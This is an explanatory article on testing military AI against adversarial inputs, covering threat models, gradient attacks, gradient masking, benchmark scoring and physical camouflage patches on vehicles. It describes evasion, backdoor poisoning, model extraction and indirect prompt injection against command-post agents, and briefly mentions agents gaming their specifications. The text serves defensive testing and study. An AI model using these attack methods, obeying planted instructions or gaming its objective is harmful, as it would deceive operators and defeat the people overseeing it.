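# Testing military AI against adversarial inputs: robustness tests, standard test suites and airworthiness

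## What is tested, and against whom

Adversarial testing of military AI means searching for inputs that an enemy could use to make a learned model fail, and measuring how often they work. Armed forces use learned models to find vehicles in aerial images, fly aircraft and draft options for commanders. An opponent who knows or guesses that a model is in use can fix panels to a vehicle, or plant text in a document, so that the model gives a wrong or harmful output. An input that an opponent chooses or alters for this purpose is called an adversarial input. Testers try to find these inputs before an opponent does, and their results help show whether a sensor, aircraft or planning tool is fit for service.

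### Learned models and the systems around them

In hand-written software, a programmer turns each requirement into instructions. If a drone must turn back when its battery falls below 20 per cent, some line of code compares the battery level with 20, and a reviewer can read that line and test values on either side. A learned model has no such line for recognising a truck. Its developers start with a mathematical function that has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and supply example images labelled with the right answers. A training program measures the function's error on those examples, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The finished function may label new trucks very well, but no document states the rule it applies, and a reviewer cannot work it out by reading the parameters.

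This weakens an inference that testers can often make with ordinary code, from a few cases to every case that runs through the same branch. A learned model may give different labels to two images that look alike to a person. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists unknown performance in untested scenarios among the problems with black-box components, and *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the department's test office, describes comprehensive testing as a challenge for many AI components. Retraining can also change every parameter at once, so a test result applies only to the exact version of the model or system tested, called the test article, and even a modest update may require new tests.

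The model is only one part of a fielded system. On a drone, a camera forms the image, software crops and rescales it, the model assigns a label and a confidence score, more software discards low-scoring results, and a radio link sends the rest to an operator. The operator may look at the picture and reject a wrong label, but a small model error may also have a large effect. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats an automated vehicle as a state machine, which is a set of modes, such as lane keeping, parking and stopped, with rules for moving between them. Different models run in each mode, and the attacker tries to bring the vehicle into a chosen one. In a simple example where that mode is "stopped", the best policy is to make the camera model detect a minor obstacle that isn't there. An image benchmark would count this as one false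 detection, even though it fully achieves the attacker's aim.

Testing has to follow the same chain. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a briefing from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, separates four levels:

1. the model and its data;
2. the model inside a system, including its security there;
3. the system with its users, and whether it helps them to understand a situation and decide;
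4. the whole capability on representative missions, in a realistic environment and against realistic adversaries.

A good score at the first level is no evidence about the operator at the third.

US forces also divide testing by purpose. In developmental testing, engineers find and fix faults, improve the design and verify that it meets its specification. In operational testing, real users try the system in realistic conditions to find out whether it works in its mission. The division is much older than machine learning. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the Air Force gathered its testing of aircraft and missiles into a single centre in 1951, and that centre still runs developmental and follow-on tests. For AI, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025)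 covers developmental testing, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing. Adversarial inputs can turn up in either kind of test. Engineers treat them as faults to repair, while operational testers treat them as evidence about whether the mission would have failed.

The testing problem differs across three kinds of defence system. The first is an image or radar detector, which takes in a picture and returns a label, often with a box around the object. The picture may come from an ordinary camera or from synthetic aperture radar, which sends microwave pulses from successive points along a flight path and combines the echoes into an image, by day or night and through smoke. Each picture has its own correct answer, so detectors are the easiest of the three to score.

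A learned controller takes measurements such as speed and attitude and sends commands to motors or control surfaces many times a second. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores the results. Because each command changes the next measurement, a slight error can grow over several seconds or the aircraft can recover from it, so testers have to judge whole flights.

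A language-model agent combines a language model, which produces text, with software that acts on that text, for example by searching a database or sending a message. A staff officer might ask one to read the day's reports and draft courses of action. If the model produces a false sentence, the agent may act on it, whereas in a chat window the sentence would only mislead the reader. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought advice on securing such agents in early 2026. Its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* focuses on the risks that appear when developers combine a model's outputs with the functions of other software.

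### Accident and attack

A drone's detector can fail even when no enemy is trying to defeat it. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, snow may cover fields that the training images showed in summer, or a new camera may render colours differently. Testers can collect snow scenes, estimate how often the drone will fly over snow, and report an expected accuracy. An average is a reasonable summary here because snow covers easy and hard scenes alike.

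Average accuracy is a poor summary of what an opponent can do. Suppose a detector recognises a truck under 999 out of 1,000 ways of draping a tarpaulin over it. Its accuracy averaged over the arrangements is 99.9 per cent, but an enemy who discovers the remaining one can use it on every truck. Testers can check for distribution shift mostly by sampling inputs, but to test for attack they mostly have to search for inputs that cause failure. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a US Army Cyber Institute briefing, complained that AI developers who consider resilience at all mostly think about robustness to expected input, and leave out hostile data and probing.

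An image alone may not reveal whether it was degraded by accident or by an opponent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the image model had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the pictures, without using mathematical optimisation. A blurred photograph of a tank might likewise come from a dirty lens or from an opponent with a smoke generator. The tester needs to know how often lenses get dirty to test for the first, but should test for the second by assuming whatever kind and amount of blur works best for the opponent.

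Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes accidental failures such as inaccuracy, so a test plan based only on its headings would omit failures caused by conditions such as snow. For agents, NIST distinguishes three risks: hostile data, a compromised model, and a model that takes harmful actions without any adversarial input. The third includes specification gaming, in which a model satisfies its objective as written but defeats its purpose. An agent's misbehaviour in a trial therefore does not by itself prove that it was attacked.

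### Four attacks

The common vocabulary for attacks is changing. On 9 November 2026 NIST issued an initial public draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Special Publication 2400-102, by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) announced it as a text focused on agents, with a new index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order tells agencies to make this substitution, so "SI" does not denote a more powerful class of machine. NIST may still alter the draft, so the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, which is the latest final text, is safer to quote in a contract or test plan. Four of the attacks it defines matter most for defence systems.

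In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input to a trained model so that the model's answer changes, often to one the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues call the modified input an adversarial example. Many well-known cases involve changes too small for a person to notice, but by their glossary's definition the modified sample only has to induce an error, so a large, conspicuous panel on a tank roof also counts if it causes one.

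In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, or tampers with the model itself, during training. A variant called a backdoor links a hidden pattern, the trigger, to a behaviour the attacker wants. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a backdoored model as operating normally until the attacker supplies a specific input. Backdoors are therefore hard to detect by testing, because a set of ordinary test images will almost certainly lack the trigger and the model will pass.

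In model extraction, an attacker recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters, typically by sending it queries and studying the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes such attackers as limited by a query budget, set by the owner's rate limits or the cost of each query. Some also exploit side channels, such as the device's response time or power draw. Extraction is seldom the final aim, and an attacker with a good copy can use it to try out evasion attacks in private.

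Prompt injection works because language-model applications combine trusted instructions and untrusted material in one stretch of text, with no separate channel for each. The attacker can be the user (direct injection) or a third party who plants instructions in something the model will later read, such as a web page (indirect injection). Indirect injection is more worrying for a command-post agent because the enemy produces or can tamper with some of what it reads, such as intercepted messages, captured documents and local news.

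Tests on a finished model are most directly relevant to evasion and prompt injection. Poisoning requires checks on where the data and the model came from. Extraction matters mainly because it affects how much a tester should assume the enemy knows.

### Writing a threat model

The claim that a detector resists attack is meaningless unless the attack is specified. A threat model is the written specification of that attack. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) characterises an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goals. For testing, it helps to split capabilities into access and limits, which gives the threat model four entries.

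The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Causing any wrong label is easier than causing a particular one, and flooding the operator with false alarms is easier still. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, which includes the model's internal parameters, to black-box, which does not, with grey-box in between. The state-machine study has a grey-box attacker, who knows all the vehicle's modes and the rules linking them but has only limited knowledge of the models.

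Access means what the attacker can alter, observe or obtain. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing such risks, provides useful questions about it. How easily can the attacker alter the digital input while the system is running? Could the attacker place an object in front of the sensor instead? What feedback does the attacker receive, and can the attacker obtain data similar to the training data? Limits specify how many queries the attacker can make, how many objects the attacker can place and of what size, and how long the attacker has before someone notices.

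Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attacker who wants a radar recogniser to mislabel a target such as a tank. The attacker cannot access the digital image but can place corner reflectors, metal plates joined so that they send radar energy back towards its source, on and around the target. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction and could aim the reflectors accordingly. Lemeire and colleagues instead searched for reflector positions that work over a range of directions. With four reflectors and white-box knowledge of a recogniser called AConvNet, the attack succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time.

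The 69.1 per cent figure applies only under the conditions just stated, and not to an attack that uses eight reflectors or lacks the parameters. It also does not describe a real radar. Lemeire and colleagues note that this type of attack had so far been evaluated only in simulation.

Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box assumption is very strong, but defend it as a way to test against the worst case. It also means testers don't have to guess how well the model's parameters will stay secret. Military readers often find the assumption unfair, since an enemy is unlikely to have the parameters. A model may fail a white-box test through an attack that no actual enemy could find, so a programme with limited money also needs results under weaker assumptions.

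### The military opponent

Much of the research concerns attackers who send altered files to an online service. A military opponent usually cannot send files to a drone's camera, but it controls the vehicles below and much of the ground around them. It has to alter the physical scene, so weather, distance and viewing angle affect how the attack appears to the camera. However, the opponent does not have to hide its alterations, because armies paint and cover their vehicles anyway. Bastian groups attacks on AI with camouflage, disguise and decoys, as countermeasures with the same ends but designed to defeat a machine instead of a person. The opponent has even more freedom with radar, because people find radar images hard to interpret. Lemeire and colleagues argue that this makes people more reliant on the algorithm and less likely to notice tampering.

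Bastian lists enemy capture of a hardened device containing the model as a route to black-box access. The captor can present images and record the model's answers without an owner limiting the query rate or noticing a suspicious pattern. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, which a technician could run by hand in a day or so. If the captor also defeats the device's protection and reads out the model's parameters, they have white-box access.

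If nothing has been lost, the enemy may be unable to query the model at all. Bastian calls this a "hidden box", where the attacker has only assumptions about how the model works or what it learned from. This secrecy gives only limited protection. In a face-recognition experiment that Bastian presented, one neural network represented the deployed system and another, of a different design, represented the attacker's guess at it. The two were trained on separate parts of a public face collection. The experimenters used a simple one-step method to make adversarial images on the guessed model, then gave them to the deployed one. The deployed model's performance dropped substantially over 100,000 image pairs.

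The set-up favoured the attacker, though, because the two networks had learned from different pictures in the same collection. An enemy guessing at classified drone imagery would have a poorer match. In an assessment of a tool for analysing online propaganda, Bastian himself acknowledged that a stand-in model may be difficult to build in a hidden-box setting. The experiment justifies including transferred attacks in a test plan, but it does not predict how often they would succeed in the field.

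The enemy also adapts. A unit that loses vehicles under one pattern of netting will try another and keep whatever seems to work, perhaps without knowing that a model was involved. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research, in which published defences looked sound against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. They therefore want evaluators to use attacks designed for the particular defence. For the same reason, a threat model should carry a date, and the loss of a drone is a good reason to revise it, because the enemy may have captured the drone.

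These tests are based more on reasoning about what an enemy could do than on records of actual attacks. Brink and colleagues found little public knowledge of real-world attacks and suspected that some studies remain unpublished because of confidentiality. Field trials would be needed to establish how well attacks work in operations.

### A drone detector as an example

Imagine a small reconnaissance drone that looks down on roads and fields. A model on board classifies each image by whether or not it shows a military vehicle. The test article consists of one version of that model, the software that rescales its images and the score above which it reports a vehicle. Testers assemble 1,000 images with known answers, none of them from the training data, and the model classifies 930 correctly. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 930 / 1,000, or 93 per cent. The other 70 are errors that no enemy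 caused. The drone and all its numbers are invented, and so are these three threat models for it:

| | Laboratory tester | Ground crew | Workshop with a captured drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong answer | The drone fails to report a parked vehicle | The drone fails to report a parked vehicle |
| Knowledge | White-box: all parameters | Hidden box: the type of camera, and public images of similar scenes | Black-box: the model's answers, but no parameters |
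| Access | Every pixel of the test images | The vehicle's surface and the ground beside it | The same, plus images shown to the captured drone |
| Limits | A small maximum change to each pixel | A few panels, half an hour, no queries | A few panels, as many queries as time allows |

A model that passes the test in the first column may still fail the others. The laboratory tester knows far more than the ground crew, but the limit on pixel changes rules out the large, visible panels that the crew can use.

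## Measuring robustness to altered digital inputs

The laboratory tester in that table has the drone model's parameters and may change every pixel slightly. For each of the 930 images that the model classifies correctly, the tester looks for a change that stays within the limit and makes the model's answer wrong. Random changes rarely work, so testers treat the search as an optimisation problem.

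The problem uses a loss function, L(x, y), which takes an image x and its right answer y and returns a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. An attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here δ is the change to the image and ε is the limit. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε is often 8/255, or about 0.03, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary digital photograph. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit because it caps the largest change to any single pixel. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of their sizes. Under either of these, the attacker can concentrate all of the permitted change in a few pixels.

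Researchers keep the limit on changes to an image small so that the correct answer stays the same. Without a limit, a tester could replace a truck with an empty field, and the model would be correct to report no vehicle.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Even a change of 0.03 per pixel can do harm. For example, a linear classifier, the simplest kind of learned model, might take an image of 100 by 100 pixels, multiply each of the 10,000 brightness values by its own weight and add up the results. A positive total means "vehicle". Some weights are positive and some are negative, and their average size is 0.01.

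The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change lowers the score by 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 on average, so all 10,000 changes together lower it by 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3. A truck that scored 2 now scores −1, and the classifier misses it.

Random noise of the same strength has far less effect, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift from noise is √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves. A model that copes well with grainy camera images can therefore still fail against an attacker.

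### Gradient attacks step by step

In a deep network, each pixel's effect depends on the other pixels, so an attacker can't read it from a fixed list of weights. The attacker instead computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. Training software already computes gradients for the network's parameters, and the same procedure works for pixels.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, credits the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, to Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one step. The attacker computes the gradient at the original image, adds ε to each pixel where the gradient is positive, and subtracts ε where it is negative:

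x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

This is the best possible attack against a linear classifier. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that was right at the start of the step may be wrong by the end.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks again after each. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the procedure as follows:

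1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then check whether the model's answer is wrong.

If a pixel starts at a brightness of 0.50, with a limit of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, a gradient that keeps pointing up raises the brightness to 0.53. It stays there because the projection undoes each further step. If the gradient later reverses because other pixels have changed, the brightness falls again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as the search needed to converge.

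The tester then counts the images the model still gets right. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with popularising the term "robust accuracy" for this measure, which originally meant accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) with a fixed step.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still gets right after the strongest attack tried within the limit. It is an upper bound because the search may have missed a damaging change to some of those images. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence's designers have to show that no attack can succeed, since one working attack is enough to refute it.

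### Why a weak attack gives a high score

Suppose the drone's software rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the model receives the image. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. The tester records a high robust accuracy, although changes large enough to cross the rounding thresholds might still fool the model. This is called gradient masking, because the defence hides the gradient that the attack needs without removing the model's weakness.

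Athalye and colleagues found three sources of masking in published defences, and a way round each:

- Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the operation normally to get the model's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Others change the image or the network at random, so one gradient is a poor guide. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
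- Very long chains of computation can make the gradient shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

Processing an image before classifying it sometimes provides real robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that first compress and rebuild the image. One, called Hyperprior, did well when the attacker used gradients computed through the defence, but its robust accuracy collapsed under substitute gradients and black-box attacks. Another, designed to rebuild more realistic images, lost little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks.

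Poor attack settings can have the same effect as masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few steps, unsuitable step sizes and the wrong loss function among common pitfalls. For example, ten steps of 0.001, starting from the original image, move a pixel by at most 0.01, so a tester who reports a limit of 0.03 has explored only a third of the allowed range.

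The hardest fault to spot is the lack of a proper adaptive attack, one redesigned for the defence under test. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined, although nearly all had undergone some adaptive testing. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

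Several simple checks can expose a failing attack. Athalye and colleagues advise testers to be suspicious if a one-step attack beats PGD, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, if random sampling finds adversarial images that PGD misses, or if raising the limit on pixel changes does not raise the success rate. With no effective limit, accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker can turn any image into any other. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one image classifier kept 16 per cent accuracy against an iterative attack with a limit of 255/255. The attack had failed, so its results at smaller limits were not evidence of robustness either.

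### Re-evaluations of published defences

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces the pattern of published defences failing under stronger attacks back to Carlini and Wagner, who evaded ten proposed detectors of adversarial images. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat models the defences' designers had chosen. The attacks reduced five of the seven to 5 per cent accuracy or less.

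In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with a fixed set of attacks. According to Talluri, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

A later group of defences uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the incoming image and lets the diffusion model clean it, in the hope that the adversarial change disappears with the noise. Earlier tests often approximated the gradient through this process to save memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computes the gradient exactly and averages over the random noise. Under this test, accuracy fell from 70.64 to 55.96 per cent for one defence, DiffPure, and from 90.10 to 40.97 per cent for another, GDMP. Talluri also cites DiffBreak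 (2025), in which Kassis and colleagues broke versions of these defences that clean the image several times and take a majority vote.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found a defence that defeats the standard test without masking gradients. The defence's designers gave each real class a dummy partner. They trained the model to put adversarial images of a truck in the "dummy truck" class, which the software then converts back to "truck". A standard attack pushes the image out of "truck" but usually into "dummy truck", so the attack fails. Yu and colleagues' attack lowers both scores at once, which forces the image into another real class. Measured robust accuracy fell from 58.61 to 29.52 per cent.

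Designing such attacks takes skilled labour, and Tramèr and colleagues said in 2020 that nobody could automate it. AI agents have since made that doubtful. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) asked language-model agents to break 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises. In the final conference version, the best combination of agents broke 37 per cent of the real implementations and 87 per cent of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 per cent of the real ones, against 13 per cent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so a test plan should assume that an enemy can now automate more of this work.

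These studies show that a designer's own robustness figure is weak evidence until someone else has tried to break the defence. They do not give a failure rate for defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, picked defences that illustrated distinct ideas, and they say that some of the underlying techniques may have merit.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the program first runs an attack such as PGD to find harmful changes, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the changed images correctly. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that

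minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation problem, and the developer solves the outer minimisation problem. Athalye and colleagues tested a model that Madry and colleagues had trained in this way and found no sign of masking. The model kept 47 per cent accuracy under their attacks at a limit of 0.031, which did not contradict the original claims.

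Adversarial training still depends on the quality of the attack used during training. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the model had learned little from a weak attack. Talluri also reports work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES, a popular variant, produced masked gradients under some training settings.

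### Attack ensembles and worst-case scoring

Different attacks cause errors on different images, so testers usually run several and count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose the laboratory tester runs two attacks on the drone model. Of the 930 images the model classified correctly before the attacks, attack A causes errors on 400 and attack B on 350. The two groups share 230 images, so together the attacks cause errors on 520. The model classifies the remaining 930 − 520 = 410 images correctly under both attacks, and its robust accuracy is 410 / 1,000, or 41 per cent. With attack A alone, it would have been 530 / 1,000, or 53 per cent.

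*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) counts an image as correct only if the model gets it right both unaltered and under each of four attacks. This rule suits an opponent who has a copy of the model and can try each attack in private, but it is too harsh on the model if the opponent has to commit to one method in advance.

The attack success rate needs a stated denominator. Attacks A and B succeed on 520 of the 930 images that the model first got right, or 56 per cent. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that divides by the whole data set, here 1,000 images. It would also count the 70 images that the model got wrong from the start as successes, so the same test would give a rate of 59 per cent.

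The standard ensemble of attacks is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein used. It combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different loss functions, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Testers have no settings to tune, so they are less likely to weaken the test by mistake.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of models scored with AutoAttack. An early snapshot of it, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, includes results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as trucks and ships. An ordinary model scored 94.78 per cent on unaltered images and 0.00 per cent under attack. Four published defences scored below 2 per cent under attack, and Madry and colleagues' model scored 44.04 per cent.

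Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives more recent scores. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data set and limit | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under AutoAttack | Average of all listed models, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 76.4% |
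| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 46.7% |

The newest entry dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind the best current methods. The scores also don't reflect weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. The dummy-class defence's 58.61 per cent came from AutoAttack, so a high score is a reason to commission an adaptive attack. *RobustBench* invites such attacks from outsiders for this reason.

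Making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. When Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with normally trained ones of exactly the same architecture, the average loss ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points across the four tracks. For a drone, this loss could outweigh the gain under attack. Suppose adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a drone's model on unaltered images from 93 to 85 per cent, but raised it under attack from 41 to 60 per cent. The adversarially trained model would make fewer errors overall only if the enemy altered more than about 30 per cent of the images.

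### Testing the attacks themselves

A robustness score depends on the attack software as well as the model. Cinà and colleagues describe AttackBench, a framework that ranks attack implementations. It runs each one against the same models and counts every time an answer or a gradient is computed, so that no attack ranks higher just by using more computing time. It then plots robust accuracy against the limit on how much the input may be changed, and the curve falls quickly for a strong attack.

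To score an attack, AttackBench combines the results of all the attacks on a model into one curve, which shows the lowest accuracy any of them achieved at each limit. The smaller the area between an attack's own curve and this one, the higher its score, called optimality. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best known result at every limit. The final ranking uses each attack's average score across all the models.

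Cinà and colleagues report on 102 attacks, nine networks and two data sets. A small group of attacks did consistently well, including APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack. More worrying for a test laboratory, different implementations of the same attack could score very differently. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9 per cent in one software library and 26 per cent in ART, a widely used toolkit. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Two laboratories could therefore both report an APGD test of the same model and obtain very different results. Optimality is also relative, so if every attack in the collection misses a weakness, the best of them still scores well.

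Auto-ART, Talluri's open-source framework, adds checks before and after the main attacks. It first screens a model for masked gradients and estimates its robustness from how well the network separates the classes internally, which takes about 12 seconds of processor time, compared with 360 for AutoAttack. It then attacks under several kinds of limit and reports the worst result. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, worst-case accuracy was on average 23.5 points below accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit alone. These models had been trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, and ℓ1 attacks lowered their accuracy most. The size of the drop depends on the limits the tester picks, since there is no natural way to equate an ℓ∞ limit with an ℓ1 limit.

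The screening results are less convincing. Talluri reports that the masking check catches 92 per cent of known cases, but there were only 12, and Talluri chose the threshold to reach that rate on them. The check relies mainly on a large average gradient, so it seems likely to miss defences whose gradients vanish. Screening could help a laboratory decide which models to attack first, but it cannot replace the attacks.

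### What a small pixel limit leaves out

A test that limits the change to each pixel can miss effective attacks, as the linear classifier shows. Suppose the ground crew's panel covers 600 of the 10,000 pixels and changes each by 0.5. With average weights, it can shift the score by 600 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 3, the same as the invisible change to the whole image. Each altered pixel changes by more than 16 times the limit of 0.03, so a test at that limit would exclude the panel. Adversarial training at that limit may not help either. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that its protection does not transfer across threat models.

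In other ways the pixel test gives the attacker too much power. The tester can alter any part of the image, even the sky, and the changes reach the model exactly as computed because they don't pass through a camera. The drone's accuracy against printed patches or netting could therefore be higher or lower than its robust accuracy of 41 per cent in the pixel test.

The pixel test is more realistic when the enemy supplies the image file. For example, an intelligence unit might use a similar model to sort photographs from social media. An opponent can set every pixel in a photograph before posting it, although the website may then compress or resize the file.

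## Tests with physical objects and military sensors

A pattern on a panel fixed to a truck passes through a printer, the air, a lens, an image sensor and software that compresses and rescales the picture before it reaches the drone's model, and each step alters it. The difference in light between a cloudy sky and a clear one would hide a brightness change of 0.03, the usual limit in pixel tests. Patterns in physical tests are therefore usually bold and easy for a person to see.

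The drone's camera captures less detail from farther away. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, a panel 1.2 metres long spans 24 pixels, but from twice the height it spans only 12. A slanted view squeezes the panel further, and fog or shadow lowers its contrast. Printing shifts the colours, which can matter a great deal. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, reports a digital experiment in which camouflage-like patterns designed to defeat a person detector lost nearly all their effect when recoloured with a different camouflage palette.

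Field tests also don't allow the exact comparison possible in pixel tests, where testers can run the same image with and without the change. The sun and the camera move between field recordings, so testers have to compare averages over many pictures.

### Expectation over transformation

Ordinary gradient attacks tend to fail once the camera moves, because they fit the change to one exact image. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a remedy that many later physical attacks use. It looks for one pattern that works on average over many views:

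maximise over x′: E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

- x is the object's original surface colouring, and x′ is the altered colouring that the attacker is looking for.
- T is a range of viewing conditions, with a probability for each. t is one draw from it, such as "from the left, far away, in dim light", and t(x′) is the picture a camera would take of the altered object under those conditions.
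- P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability that the model gives to y*, the label the attacker wants, when it receives that picture.
- E is the average over the conditions in T. The attacker estimates it from a fresh sample of conditions at each step of the search.
- d measures how different the altered and original objects look in the picture, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the pattern.

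Taking the logarithm makes the search more likely to choose a pattern that works from every view than one that works very well from only some. Suppose pattern A gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 from two views, and pattern B gets 0.5 and 0.4. The plain averages are almost equal, but the average logarithm is −2.36 for A and −0.80 for B, so the search chooses B.

An attacker who wants to hide a vehicle replaces the first term with one that rewards a low detection score. An army that doesn't mind a conspicuous panel can drop the second term and limit the panel's size instead.

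Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered colouring, and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. An image classifier labelled the turtle "rifle", as intended, in 82 photographs and the baseball "espresso", also as intended, in 59. It classified unaltered prints correctly every time. In simulation, the average success rate over 200 altered objects was 83.4 per cent.

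The method's weak point is T, the attacker's guess about the real world. If T leaves out fog, the pattern isn't optimised to work in fog, but a wider T generally requires a more visible change. Averaging over conditions can also hide failures. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) reports that some conditions still defeated patterns made this way, and proposes optimising for the worst condition instead. Testers have a similar reason to report results separately for each distance, angle and kind of light, because if a drone always flies at 100 metres, an enemy only needs a pattern that works from that distance.

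### Cars seen from above

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a trial similar to the drone example. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. Some cars carried a printed panel of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and others stood between long printed strips on the ground. They had white-box access to the detector, a version of the common YOLOv3 design. To measure the patterns' effect, they divided the detector's average confidence that an object was present when a pattern was used by its average confidence when none was used.

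| Pattern and place | Reduction in confidence, stored images | Reduction in confidence, real cars |
|---|---|---|
| Roof panel, street | 71% | 66–80% |
| Ground strips, street | 81% | 25–57% |
| Roof panel, car park | 88% | 25–79% |

The strips did best on stored images but worse than the roof panels on the street. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that small errors in placement and angle shift the strips relative to the car, whereas a roof panel moves with it. Their table of physical results is the one Du and colleagues published, so the two papers count as one field trial.

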